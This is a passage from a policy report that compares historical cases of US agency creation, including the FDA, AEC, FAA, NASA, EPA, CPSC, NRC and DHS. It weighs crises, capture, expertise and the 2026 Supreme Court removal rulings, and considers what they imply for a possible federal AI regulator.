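Later scandals did not lead to a new agency either. According to the Daily Dot, when Gillibrand reintroduced her bill in 2021, her office cited the theft of data on 530 million Facebook users and the collection of people's photographs from the internet by Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. That October, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave senators internal research on the harm Instagram could do to teenagers and asked for a specialized regulator. Many members praised her, but Congress did not create one.

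The Cambridge Analytica affair shows that a scandal alone is not enough to make Congress create an agency. It is weak evidence about whether a disaster would have been enough, because it was a privacy violation with no identifiable victims, unlike a steamboat explosion.

### Whether one agency could have the right expertise

Some critics thought a general technology regulator was a bad idea even if Congress could pass a bill to create one. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute and his co-author, Neil Chilson, argued in the institute's paper *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* that Congress should create an agency only where it needs specialized knowledge. AI has a common technical core, but judging whether a use is safe requires knowledge of medicine, policing or transport, and that knowledge is already spread across dozens of agencies. A body with power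 over every use would be a "shadow legislator" for the whole economy. They also noted that the United States has never had a general regulator for software or computers.

Lenhart, a former congressional and White House adviser who was undecided about licensing, shared part of this doubt. She was glad that regulators approve drugs before sale, but thought that assessing the risks of online platforms would take experts from across the government because the platforms have so many uses. A 2020 law article, whose abstract appeared on the blog barnoldlaw (2020), also questioned Calo's and Tutt's ideas, arguing that AI's speed, complexity and unpredictability strain the ordinary methods of administrative law, whichever agency uses them.

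Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, answered such objections in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*. He accepted that existing regulators would handle AI in their own sectors, but argued that their separate decisions would not produce a national policy and noted that the FTC's main statute dated from 1914. His proposed agency would identify a risk, bring in industry experts to help write a code of conduct, and decide whether the code was acceptable. It could then penalize companies that broke it. Bennet's Code Council followed much the same plan.

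Wheeler's method is a better response to the complaint that regulation is too slow than to the complaint about expertise, because the agency would still have to judge codes for very different uses. MacCarthy avoided this problem by proposing stronger powers for existing agencies over AI in lending, hiring and similar fields, and a digital regulator only for industries such as search, social media and online shopping.

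The objection that sector agencies have more expertise is strong against an agency that would judge every use of AI. It is weaker against one that regulates a single industry, or one that tests models for a few dangers that exist before anyone has chosen a use, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks. No sector agency has special knowledge of how to test a general-purpose model.

Deciding which companies the agency would regulate would still be difficult. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, observed that Walmart would be an AI company if the definition included every company developing AI for its own use. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order instead set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, which was simpler but just high enough to exclude every model then in use.

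### The risk of capture

Thierer and Chilson also warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. They thought the danger was greatest in an agency for one industry, because the agency and the established companies would both want to avoid disruption. Companies such as OpenAI could help write licensing rules that smaller rivals or open-source developers could not afford to follow.

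Supporters of regulation also worried about capture. The AI Now Institute said that user fees paid for 65 percent of the FDA's work. That share fits the drug review program, but fees cover a little under half of the FDA's whole budget. The institute also noted that Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner. An agency could close this "revolving door" by barring its staff from later industry jobs, but it might then be unable to hire experts.

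Tutt admitted that a powerful central agency could be captured but thought the likelier alternative was "incoherence and inaction". The bills contained some protections. Bennet and Welch's bill would have barred commissioners from owning stock in companies with a significant interest in the commission's work, and exempted small platforms. Warren and Graham's would have required licenses only from the largest companies, which Lenhart thought answered much of the concern about competition. But Bennet and Welch's bill would also have given platforms a third of the seats on the council drafting rules for them.

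The risk of capture is a reason to design a new agency carefully, but it does not by itself favor existing agencies, because companies lobby those too and hire their former officials. The objection is most serious for licensing, because a company that already has a license gains when its competitors cannot get one.

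## What triggers agency creation: the cases compared

In eight of the ten cases, the government created an agency or gave an existing one major new powers. In the other two, recombinant DNA and digital technology, existing bodies kept responsibility. The table shows the number of months between the event that most accounts treat as the trigger and the President's signature. The EPA had no founding statute, so its count ends on the day the agency opened.

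| Case | Usual trigger | Months to law | Plan ready at the trigger? | Built from | President's position | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 1938 | Elixir deaths, October 1937 | 8 | Yes, a 1933 bill, but without the new-drug rule | The FDA itself | In favor, but not a priority | New powers for a bureau |
| AEC, 1946 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 12 | War Department draft, which failed | Manhattan Engineer District | Backed the Army's bill, then McMahon's approach | Five-member commission |
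| FAA, 1958 | Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | 26 | Study under way | CAA and parts of other bodies | Planned a bill for 1959, then hurried | Agency with one head |
| NASA, 1958 | Sputnik, October 1957 | 10 | No | NACA | Leaned toward the Defense Department, then proposed NASA | Agency with one head |
| EPA, 1970 | Santa Barbara oil spill, January 1969 | 22 | No | Programs from several departments | Created it by reorganization plan | Agency with one head |
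| CPSC, 1972 | No single event; Congress ordered a study in November 1967 | 59 | No; the study produced a draft in 1970 | Programs under four older laws | Wanted HEW to have the powers | Five-member commission |
| NRC, 1974 | Oil embargo, October 1973 | 12 | Yes, Nixon's June 1973 proposal | AEC regulatory staff | Proposed it | Five-member commission |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' warning, July 1974 | No law | No | NIH kept the work | Wanted HEW to license laboratories | None |
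| DHS, 2002 | September 11, 2001 | 14 | Yes, the Hart-Rudman plan | 22 agencies | Opposed a department until spring 2002 | Cabinet department |
| Digital regulator | Cambridge Analytica, March 2018 | No law | No bill | FTC kept the work | No President proposed one | None |

The median for the successful cases, excluding the CPSC, is 12 months, but most of the counts would change with a different starting date. The FAA's falls from 26 months to three if it starts with the Maryland collision of May 1958. The NRC's rises from 12 months to 40 if it starts in June 1971, when the AEC published its disputed cooling standards. The EPA's is seven months counted from Earth Day, or 98 counted from the publication of *Silent Spring*.

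The time from a disaster to a law mostly measures how fast Congress finishes work it has already begun. The 1938 drug law took eight months from the elixir sulfanilamide deaths but 60 months from the first bill, about as long as the product safety law took without any disaster. The 1962 drug amendments took three months from the *Washington Post* story about Frances Kelsey and 34 months from the start of Kefauver's hearings.

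### Accidents, rivals, slow harm and failing agencies

Sudden accidents led to the 1938 drug law and the FAA. The first showed that nobody had to test the elixir, and the second showed that nobody on the ground had to keep the two airliners apart. Both fit Birkland's idea of a focusing event. His full definition, given in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), also requires that the harm fall on an identifiable place or group. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract.

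Foreign rivalry explains why Congress created NASA, but only partly explains why it created the AEC, because Congress was mainly deciding who should own a weapon that the American government had built and used. The September 11 attacks were as sudden as any accident, but they were deliberate, and Congress responded by reorganizing the government's defenses instead of regulating a new industry.

The EPA and the CPSC were mostly responses to harm that had accumulated over years. Kingdon calls the statistics that reveal such problems "indicators." The CPSC's supporters relied almost entirely on injury estimates, and they waited longer for a law than anyone except the drug reformers. The EPA's supporters could also point to vivid accidents, and Nixon's reorganization plan meant they did not need a vote in Congress.

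The NRC came from conflict inside an existing agency, over how the AEC had handled safety research and bad news.

The claim that agencies follow crises therefore clearly holds for four of the eight agencies: the FDA, the FAA, NASA and DHS. The AEC is a fifth if the use of the atomic bomb counts as a crisis. The EPA is a doubtful case because concern about pollution was already rising before 1969, and the NRC is doubtful because the embargo had nothing to do with reactor safety. The CPSC is an exception.

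Repeated disasters seem to matter more than single ones in triggering agency creation. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem builds up, rather than after a one-off disaster. Congress responded to the Grand Canyon collision mainly with money and a temporary board, and created the FAA only after two more collisions. Seven explosions preceded the steamboat act of 1852.

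### Starting reform or speeding it up

Reformers had a plan before the trigger for the drug law, the NRC and DHS. The same was true of the FAA if its trigger was the 1958 collisions, because Curtis had finished his report a year earlier. In all four cases the crisis mostly affected when Congress acted, though the drug law might have failed again without a crisis.

NASA's creation is the best example of reform that began with an event. Congress had no bill for a civilian space agency before Sputnik, and Eisenhower did not settle on one until March 1958. The AEC is similar, although the War Department had begun drafting a bill while the bomb was still secret.

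A crisis can also change what a plan contains. After the elixir deaths, Congress added premarket approval to the drug bill. After September 11, it merged 22 agencies, although the Hart-Rudman Commission had wanted to combine only four. The elixir deaths led to a better bill because they exposed a specific failure that a specific rule could fix. The September 11 attacks created pressure for a large change but didn't show which offices belonged together.

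### Disasters that produced something smaller

A fair test of whether crises trigger agency creation has to start with disasters as well as agencies, and ask how many of the disasters led to an agency. Studying only the agencies that Congress created introduces selection bias, because looking back from an agency for an earlier crisis will nearly always turn one up. Aircraft had collided in midair many times before 1956, and the Cuyahoga River had burned repeatedly before 1969, so some accident would have preceded almost any law on aviation or pollution.

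In December 1984, gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned most of the business. Congress first responded 22 months later, in October 1986, with a law requiring companies to tell officials and the public about hazardous chemicals at their plants. It created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in November 1990, as part of a large clean air law. This was 71 months after Bhopal but only 13 months after an explosion killed 23 workers at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, so Bhopal may not have been the main cause.

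The Chemical Safety Board has five seats and, like the National Transportation Safety Board, no power to regulate. It opened in January 1998, 13 years after the Bhopal disaster.

The response to Deepwater Horizon was much faster and did not need Congress. The drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill that lasted 87 days. The Minerals Management Service, a bureau of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue and enforced safety rules. On May 19, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the department to divide those three jobs among separate offices. He could do this alone because a predecessor had created the bureau by departmental order in 1982. The department finished the split in October 2011.

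Salazar's order resembled the breakup of the AEC, but it moved existing powers without adding any. In July 2010 the House voted 209 to 193 for a bill that would have written a similar split into law, but the Senate never voted on it.

Both disasters happened in industries that already had regulators. The EPA and OSHA covered chemical plants, so Congress could add duties instead of creating a new regulator. The same was true of Three Mile Island, which led to changes at the NRC. A disaster is more likely to produce a new agency when no existing one is clearly responsible, or when Congress no longer trusts the one that is.

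*After Disaster* (Birkland 1997) compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock over oil spill legislation, while Three Mile Island had less concrete results because nuclear politics was already polarized. Even the *Exxon Valdez* spill led to stricter rules for existing bodies, not a new agency. According to Birkland's summary of the book in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, the amount of damage and news coverage correlated with official attention. Later results varied with the internal politics of each field.

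DeLeo and colleagues tested the limits of the idea by comparing the number of human cases in several disease outbreaks from 1995 to 2020 with mentions of those diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*. COVID-19 received a great deal of attention in both, but it developed too gradually and spread too widely to fit Birkland's definition. Writing in early 2021, they found little sign yet of lessons that would apply to later outbreaks.

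*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to stricter rules and reorganized institutions. The closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (2017), acknowledges that the editors mostly chose crises that were followed by some regulatory change, so the book is better evidence of how governments respond than of how often they do. The chapter suggests that mass shootings and Hurricane Katrina may be crises that were not followed by significant regulatory change. It also identifies a major reform that no crisis preceded, the 1990 program to reduce acid rain.

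### How bargaining shapes the result

A crisis may explain why Congress acts, but not the form of the agency it creates. The political scientist Terry Moe addressed agency design in a 1989 essay, arguing that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective", as quoted in *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, a set of student notes on the essay published by Wikisum.

Moe argues that the interest groups that want an agency protect it with detailed rules because their opponents may one day control the government. These rules also make the agency rigid. Opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for procedures that let them delay or appeal decisions. Presidents then add their own controls. Moe's examples were the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency.

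Several other laws fit this account. The apple growers won a provision for court review in the 1938 drug law, and the armed forces won the right to appeal AEC decisions. The CPSC had to invite outsiders to write its safety standards before it could write them itself. But Moe relied on three agencies from the same period, and any awkward provision can look like a concession in hindsight. Some had other causes. The EPA's divided structure, for example, came partly from Ruckelshaus's decision to keep the old program offices.

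Amy Zegart argued in *Flawed by Design* (1999) that national security agencies come about differently. She studied the National Security Council, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency. Few interest groups cared about them and most members of Congress had little to gain from the subject, so the main contest was between the President and departments protecting their own authority. DHS fits both accounts, because White House aides drafted the plan in secret to bypass the departments, and unions then fought the administration in the Senate over personnel rules.

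### Agencies that Presidents create

Congress does not create most federal agencies. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, counted 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995. Statutes created 180, department orders 172, executive orders 43 and reorganization plans 30. Only the EPA, among the eight successful cases, began without a statute, so famous regulators give a misleading picture of how agencies usually start.

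Agencies created by Congress lasted 17.6 years on average, compared with 12.1 for those created by department order and 8.8 for those created by executive order. Many were still open when the data ended in 1997, so the true averages are higher. Agencies created by reorganization plan lasted about as long as statutory ones. About a third of the statutory agencies had leaders with fixed terms, but none of those created by executive or department order did.

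Howell and Lewis also studied when Presidents create agencies without Congress. They measured division in Congress by how far apart members' political views were, within each chamber and between the House and Senate. A shift from a fairly united Congress to a fairly divided one raised the probability that a new agency came from executive action by 10 or 18 percent, depending on the measure. Presidents also created more agencies in wartime. Divided government, when the President's party does not control both chambers, reduced executive creation in one set of models but had little clear effect in another.

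Congress can still refuse to pay for an agency it did not want, but refusing is harder once the agency is working. John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order, and it already had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers abroad when Congress took up a law for it. A President acting alone can do much less to create a regulator, which needs staff and also legal power over private companies.

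### Party control and independent commissions

*An Empirical Analysis of the Establishment of Independent Agencies* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) summarizes Patrick Corrigan and Richard Revesz's study of 68 agencies created by statute between 1887 and 2015. Party control explained little of the variation in the agencies' independence, although legal scholars have often assumed that Congress prefers independent commissions when the other party holds the presidency. Control of the Senate mattered more than control of the House, and Congress was less likely to add removal protection under a popular President.

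Lewis (2018), in *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, defended his earlier study. He objected that Corrigan and Revesz had left out bureaus inside departments, which the President usually controls, and had misdated some agencies, such as the Labor Department, whose start they put in 1977. He estimated that divided government made protection from the President more likely only when the opposition was strong, with roughly 57 to 63 percent of House seats. He could not rule out zero effect for four of his five measures of protection.

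Divided government does not predict well which of the seven new agencies were commissions. Six began under it, but only two of those six, the CPSC and the NRC, were commissions. The AEC was also a commission, but a Democratic Congress created it under a Democratic President. Lewis's condition fits the cases slightly better. Democrats held about 54 percent of House seats in 1958, when Congress gave the FAA and NASA single heads, and about 59 percent in 1972, when it made the CPSC a commission. The NRC may have been a commission only because the AEC was one.

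### How often Congress acts on a new technology

In a later book, *Harnessing Disruption*, Kreps describes how new technologies repeatedly spread before governments have rules for them. Her 2024 article on the same theme uses the political science idea of "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress waits for the public, journalists or interest groups to complain. She argues that companies may then change course without a new law. For example, Facebook's Beacon feature showed users' purchases on other websites to their friends. In 2007, after almost 70,000 people signed a petition, Facebook let users turn it off.

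The ten cases support Kreps more than the number of new agencies suggests, because most of the technologies were no longer new when Congress acted. Medicines, household goods and polluting factories had long existed, and airlines had operated for decades before the FAA was created. Only atomic energy and spaceflight got a new agency within a few years of their first use, and the government owned both. Recombinant DNA and online platforms were new and at least partly private, and neither got an agency.

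Radio, which is not one of the ten cases, is a counterexample. Commercial broadcasting began in 1920, and Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927. Stations were interfering with one another's signals, and many broadcasters wanted the government to assign frequencies. Congress can evidently act on a private technology within a decade when the industry itself needs the government to resolve conflicts among its members.

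### Conditions that recur

The two failures help show which conditions matter, because something that also held for them cannot be enough to produce an agency.

| Condition | Eight successful cases | Two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Existing staff or programs to build on | 8 | 2 |
| President wanted a new agency or new powers | 8 | 1 |
| Visible physical harm, or a foreign rival | 7 | 0 |
| Plan or bill written before the final push in Congress | 6 | 2 |
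| Temporary committee, reorganization plan, or sponsor who led the relevant panel | At least 6 | 1 |
| Sudden event within about two years | 4 clear, 3 arguable | 1 |

The evidence is strongest for existing staff as a condition for creating an agency. Howell and Lewis note that new agencies are rarely built from nothing, and Kelly reached the same conclusion from fewer cases. But existing staff can also make a new agency unnecessary, as staff at NIH and the FTC did. Every successful case also had presidential support, although Nixon disagreed with Congress about where to put product safety regulation, and Carter's support was not enough to pass the recombinant DNA bill.

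The clearest difference between the cases where Congress created an agency and those where it didn't is the presence of visible harm or a foreign rival. The NRC is the only agency Congress created without either, and it did so by splitting an agency that already regulated reactors. Congress created no agency for recombinant DNA, which had made nobody ill, or for online privacy after Cambridge Analytica, when few Facebook users could say how it had harmed them.

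Six successful cases had a plan ready, but digital reformers eventually had several detailed plans too, so a plan helps mainly when something else pushes Congress to act. Control of the committee may also matter. Temporary committees handled atomic energy, space and homeland security, and Monroney and Magnuson led the panels that considered their own bills, while Bennet and Gillibrand did not sit on the committee that received theirs. Kennedy got his bill through committee, but it never got a vote on the Senate floor.

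A sudden event has the least consistent support as a trigger, although it is the most familiar explanation. No such event led to the CPSC, its role is debatable for three other agencies, and a sudden scandal failed to produce a digital regulator. A comparison of only ten well-known cases can rule out simple claims, such as that a crisis is always necessary, but it cannot show how likely Congress is to create an agency after the next disaster.

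## How durable a new commission is in law

For most of the past century, Congress protected regulatory commissions from the President mainly by limiting his power to dismiss their members. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Trump v. Slaughter* and cast doubt on it at almost every other commission. A new commission would still be hard to abolish, but Congress probably can't stop a President from controlling one with binding powers, and a later Congress can cut off its money without repealing the statute that created it.

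### Removal protection before 2025

The Constitution sets out how the President appoints officers, but impeachment is the only way it provides to remove them. In 1789 the First Congress debated who could dismiss the heads of the new departments, and it passed laws on the assumption that the President could. Lawyers still argue about whether those laws meant that he could always dismiss an executive officer, or only when no statute said otherwise.

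The first major ruling on the President's power to remove officials was *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 law required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster, and President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without it. The Court struck down the consent requirement. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that the President had to be able to remove officials who carried out the laws for him.

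Nine years later the Court made an exception. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, although the 1914 statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Humphrey died, and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the executor, reasoning that the FTC had no executive power. In the Court's account, the commission helped Congress by filling in the details of laws and the courts by hearing cases. Within weeks the House added the same protection to the bill for the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB).

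The Court later abandoned that description of the FTC but kept the result. In 1988 it upheld removal protection for an independent prosecutor by asking whether the limit interfered too much with the President's work. In 2010 it began to restrict Congress, rejecting a structure in which the President could not easily dismiss certain officials and those officials could not easily dismiss their subordinates. *Seila Law* (2020) ended protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested in his opinion that Congress could solve the problem by giving the bureau several heads.

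### How the Court decided *Slaughter*

President Donald Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials after returning to office in January 2025. In March he fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but cited none of the statute's grounds for removal. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*, but lost 6 to 3 in the Supreme Court.

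Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single President. The framers preferred one President to a council partly because voters would know whom to blame. One person cannot carry out every law, so the President needs assistants, and in Roberts's view the President can answer for their work only if he can dismiss them. Roberts read the 1789 debate and *Myers* as settling the point.

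Roberts then looked at what the FTC does. It enforces about 80 statutes, writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues in federal court. The Court had classified each of these powers as executive in earlier cases. That left *Humphrey's Executor* without its main premise, and the majority overruled whatever remained of it. Slaughter had proposed that judges ask only whether a limit on removal was reasonable. Roberts replied that this test would let Congress remove the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department from the President's control.

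Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the Constitution's silence left the question to Congress and the President, who had been creating independent commissions together since 1887. In her view, accountability to the President was one constitutional value among several, along with continuity and impartial administration. The President already had influence over the FTC because he chose its chair and his budget office reviewed its requests.

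Sotomayor warned that a commission's other protections depend on limiting the President's power to fire its members. A President can get around a cap on members from one party by firing everyone from the other party, and a seven-year term gives members little security if he can end it at any time. By the date of the ruling, the five-member FTC had two commissioners left.

The majority is more convincing about the FTC itself, which plainly does things that the 1935 Court thought it did not do. The majority's historical argument is more open to dispute, because the House in 1789 was mostly deciding whether the President could dismiss officers without the Senate, and no statute listing permitted causes was before it. The dissent is strongest on reliance, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, a member of the majority, partly agreed. He wrote separately that Congress might never have given commissions so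 much power if it had known that Presidents would control them. He added that a President could veto any attempt to take the power back, so a grant made by simple majority might need two-thirds of each chamber to undo.

Members of Congress who write a law creating an agency must now expect every future President to control the agency's powers. Some who would have trusted a balanced commission to issue licenses may refuse to give that power to a President they oppose.

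### What the ruling left open

Roberts limited the decision to officials who exercise executive power. He did not define that power, but he wrote that an agency has it when it carries out a law against private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect a commission's members from removal without cause if the commission issues binding rules, decides cases or sues for the government.

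The Court did not decide whether Congress can restrict the removal of judges in special tribunals such as the Tax Court. It also did not directly address inferior officers, who work under a superior whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Congress can let a department head appoint such officers, and older cases allowed it to restrict their removal. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), a law firm's memo, predicts challenges to removal protections for inferior officers and ordinary civil servants.

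For a technical regulator, Congress might accept that the President controls the commissioners but protect the chief scientist who runs the tests from being fired at will. The 2010 decision would not forbid this, because the President could remove the scientist's superiors at will, leaving only one layer of protection. The reasoning in *Slaughter* might still forbid it, especially if the scientist could block a product from sale.

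Staff may lose protection against dismissal without a new court ruling. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 regulation moved tens of thousands of positions into a category exempt from the usual protections. In 2025, Trump also ordered many independent agencies to submit major rules to the White House for review.

A body that only studies and reports might still qualify for independence, since the majority repeated an older distinction between suing to enforce a law and gathering information for Congress. But the boundary is uncertain. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which cannot regulate, among the agencies likely to lose their independence. Trump had already dismissed Alvin Brown, the vice chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, another purely investigative body, in May 2025.

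Congress could try to insulate an AI testing office from the President by placing it in the legislative branch. Such an office could not license anyone or impose fines, and it is not fully settled whether the President could dismiss its head. Trump tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office in the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court let her remain in office during her lawsuit without ruling on whether he had that power.

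### What *Cook* decided about the Federal Reserve

Summaries of *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which the Supreme Court issued on the same day as *Slaughter*, differ on how much it settled. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) calls it a narrow ruling about a governor's chance to argue her case. Jones Day describes it as upholding a limit on removal. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* emphasizes what the Court avoided deciding. All three descriptions have some support in the opinion.

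In August 2025 Trump wrote to Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, that he was dismissing her because she might have made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. The law gives governors 14-year terms and lets the President remove them "for cause." A district judge ordered that Cook stay in office while she sued. The administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, but the Court refused by a vote of 5 to 4.

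Roberts said he was deciding the request on narrow grounds. The statute entitled Cook to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and a social media post demanding her resignation was not enough. He did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether Trump could dismiss her after a proper hearing, so Trump may try again.

The opinion also went well beyond those grounds. It held that courts can review a President's claim to have cause, and that they can keep a governor in office during a lawsuit. It set a "substantial threshold" for cause without fully defining it. It also declared the governors' protection constitutional, although the administration had not challenged it. Roberts raised the point to answer Justice Clarence Thomas, who would have applied *Slaughter* to the Federal Reserve if the Court reached the question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the issue was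 outside the case.

A lawyer could therefore argue that the constitutional passage was unnecessary to the result and does not bind later courts. Lower courts are unlikely to disregard it, because five justices wrote that they were "upholding the constitutionality of the Federal Reserve as currently structured." However, only two justices, Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, were in the majority in both cases.

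### Whether an AI regulator could use the same exception

The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on the precedent of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private stockholders chose most of their directors, and Presidents did not control the banks. Roberts thought the founders wanted to keep politics away from the money supply, and that the Federal Reserve continued their arrangement. Commercial banks own the regional Reserve Banks, and the Federal Reserve sets its own budget.

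The Court had signaled this view in an earlier order that called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity," as quoted in Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). Kagan replied that the Fed's independence had the same legal foundation as that of the NLRB, one of whose members the Court was letting Trump dismiss.

Supporters of an independent AI regulator could use part of Roberts's reasoning about the Federal Reserve. He wrote that the Fed had to appear independent as well as be independent, because mere suspicion of political control could damage confidence in it. Similarly, a safety test on an AI model is of little use if people think the White House chose the result. But that argument would apply equally to drug approvals and reactor licenses, and the Court did not accept it for the FTC.

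The larger obstacle is historical precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may need an example from the founding era to justify their independence. The steamboat inspection board of 1852 was created six decades too late to serve as that example, and its members probably had no protection from removal.

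Congress could not safely solve this by putting AI regulation inside the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed extra powers "attenuated from monetary policy." The footnote does not forbid doing so, but it makes a lawsuit more likely. A commission that licenses or fines AI developers would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*.

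### The product safety and nuclear commissions after the dismissals

Trump fired the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in May 2025. A federal judge in Maryland reinstated them in June, but the Supreme Court suspended that order in July because it saw no important difference between the CPSC and the National Labor Relations Board. One of the two remaining members left in August, leaving only the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, on a commission that Congress had designed for five members.

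The CPSC's statute requires a quorum of at least two members even when other seats are empty, so any new rule that Feldman adopted alone would have been open to challenge. The staff kept issuing warnings and negotiating recalls. The administration's plan to move this work into a cabinet department would need an act of Congress. Sotomayor later warned that a President could fire members until only the chair remained. Dismissals and a resignation had already left the CPSC in that position.

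The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost fewer members. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, in June 2025, without giving a cause, according to Hanson. Another commissioner resigned that summer, leaving three, the minimum the NRC needs to do business. The Senate confirmed a new member, Ho Nieh, late in the year. The NRC continued to license reactors while it rewrote its rules on Trump's orders.

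Both commissions still existed when the Court ruled in June 2026, and Sotomayor named both among those likely to become ordinary executive agencies. They kept their powers even though their members lost protection from removal. When the Court has found a removal limit unconstitutional, it has usually struck out that clause and left the rest of the statute in force.

The NRC is in better condition than the CPSC, probably more because of its work than its legal form. The industry and the White House both need the NRC to license reactors, while few manufacturers need the CPSC to approve anything. An AI regulator that issued licenses would have similar support for staying in operation, but that support would not make its decisions independent.

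### Who controls the money

Appropriators can use the yearly spending bills to reward or punish an agency without changing its powers, and they can forbid it to spend money on a particular rule. The yearly schedule also helps an agency's opponents, because if Congress cannot agree on a spending bill, the agency's money runs out even though its statute is still in force.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the clearest example of an agency that Congress closed by cutting off its funding. Congress created it in October 1972, the same month as the CPSC, to give members expert advice on technical subjects. A board with equal numbers of members from each party and chamber oversaw its work, and it produced about 750 reports. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, their leaders wanted to show that they could cut Congress's own spending. The OTA cost about $22 million a year. The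 House voted to save a smaller version, but the final budget provided only enough money to close the office, which shut in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that established it.

The OTA had few defenders outside Congress because no company needed its permission to do anything. A legislative office for testing AI would be in the same position. Congress could protect it fairly well from the President, but could also end it by denying it funding in a single budget.

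Industry fees only partly protect an agency's budget. The FDA and the NRC both charge the companies they regulate, but Congress still decides each year how much the agencies may spend. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is more secure because it can spend its fees without an annual vote. Fees would also be riskier in frontier AI than in banking, because a handful of developers would supply most of the money and the regulator might hesitate to close one of them.

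The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a stronger arrangement, under which it can draw money from the Federal Reserve each year up to a limit set by statute. Lenders argued that this violated the Constitution's rule that public money may be spent only under an appropriation made by law. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, 7 to 2, in May 2024. Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may use it. Congress could fund an AI regulator the same way.

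Self-funding removes the yearly risk of a stalemate over money, but an agency's head can still decline to ask for funds, and Congress can still lower the limit on them. In February 2025 Russell Vought, who was both the bureau's acting director and Trump's budget director, wanted to shrink the bureau and told the Federal Reserve that he needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding almost in half in a budget law, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

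A President may also withhold money that Congress has approved. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump hold back $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued.

### Substitutes for removal protection

Congress can still make it harder for a President to use a commission quickly or in secret. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules, supermajority votes, Senate confirmation and required procedures among the options open to Congress after *Slaughter*. The last two rows of the table below draw on older environmental law and on Gorsuch's point about what Congress would have delegated.

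| Tool | How it limits a President | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum rule | A commission with too few members cannot act | Vacancies can stop all work |
| Supermajority vote | Some members of the other party must agree | Deadlock, even on urgent dangers |
| Senate confirmation | Senators can reject or delay nominees | Long vacancies |
| Required notice, evidence and public comment | Courts can overturn a rushed or unexplained rule | Slower response to new technology |
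| Deadlines that citizens can enforce in court | Officials cannot simply ignore a duty | Judges and litigants set priorities |
| A clause ending certain powers if a court removes the agency's protection | A President cannot inherit powers meant for an independent body | One lawsuit could end regulation |

Quorum rules constrain a President most when he wants the agency to do more, because senators can refuse to confirm the members it needs to adopt his rules. A President who wants less regulation can stop the commission from acting by firing enough members to deny it a quorum. Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox left the NLRB without a quorum for most of 2025, so it could not decide appeals.

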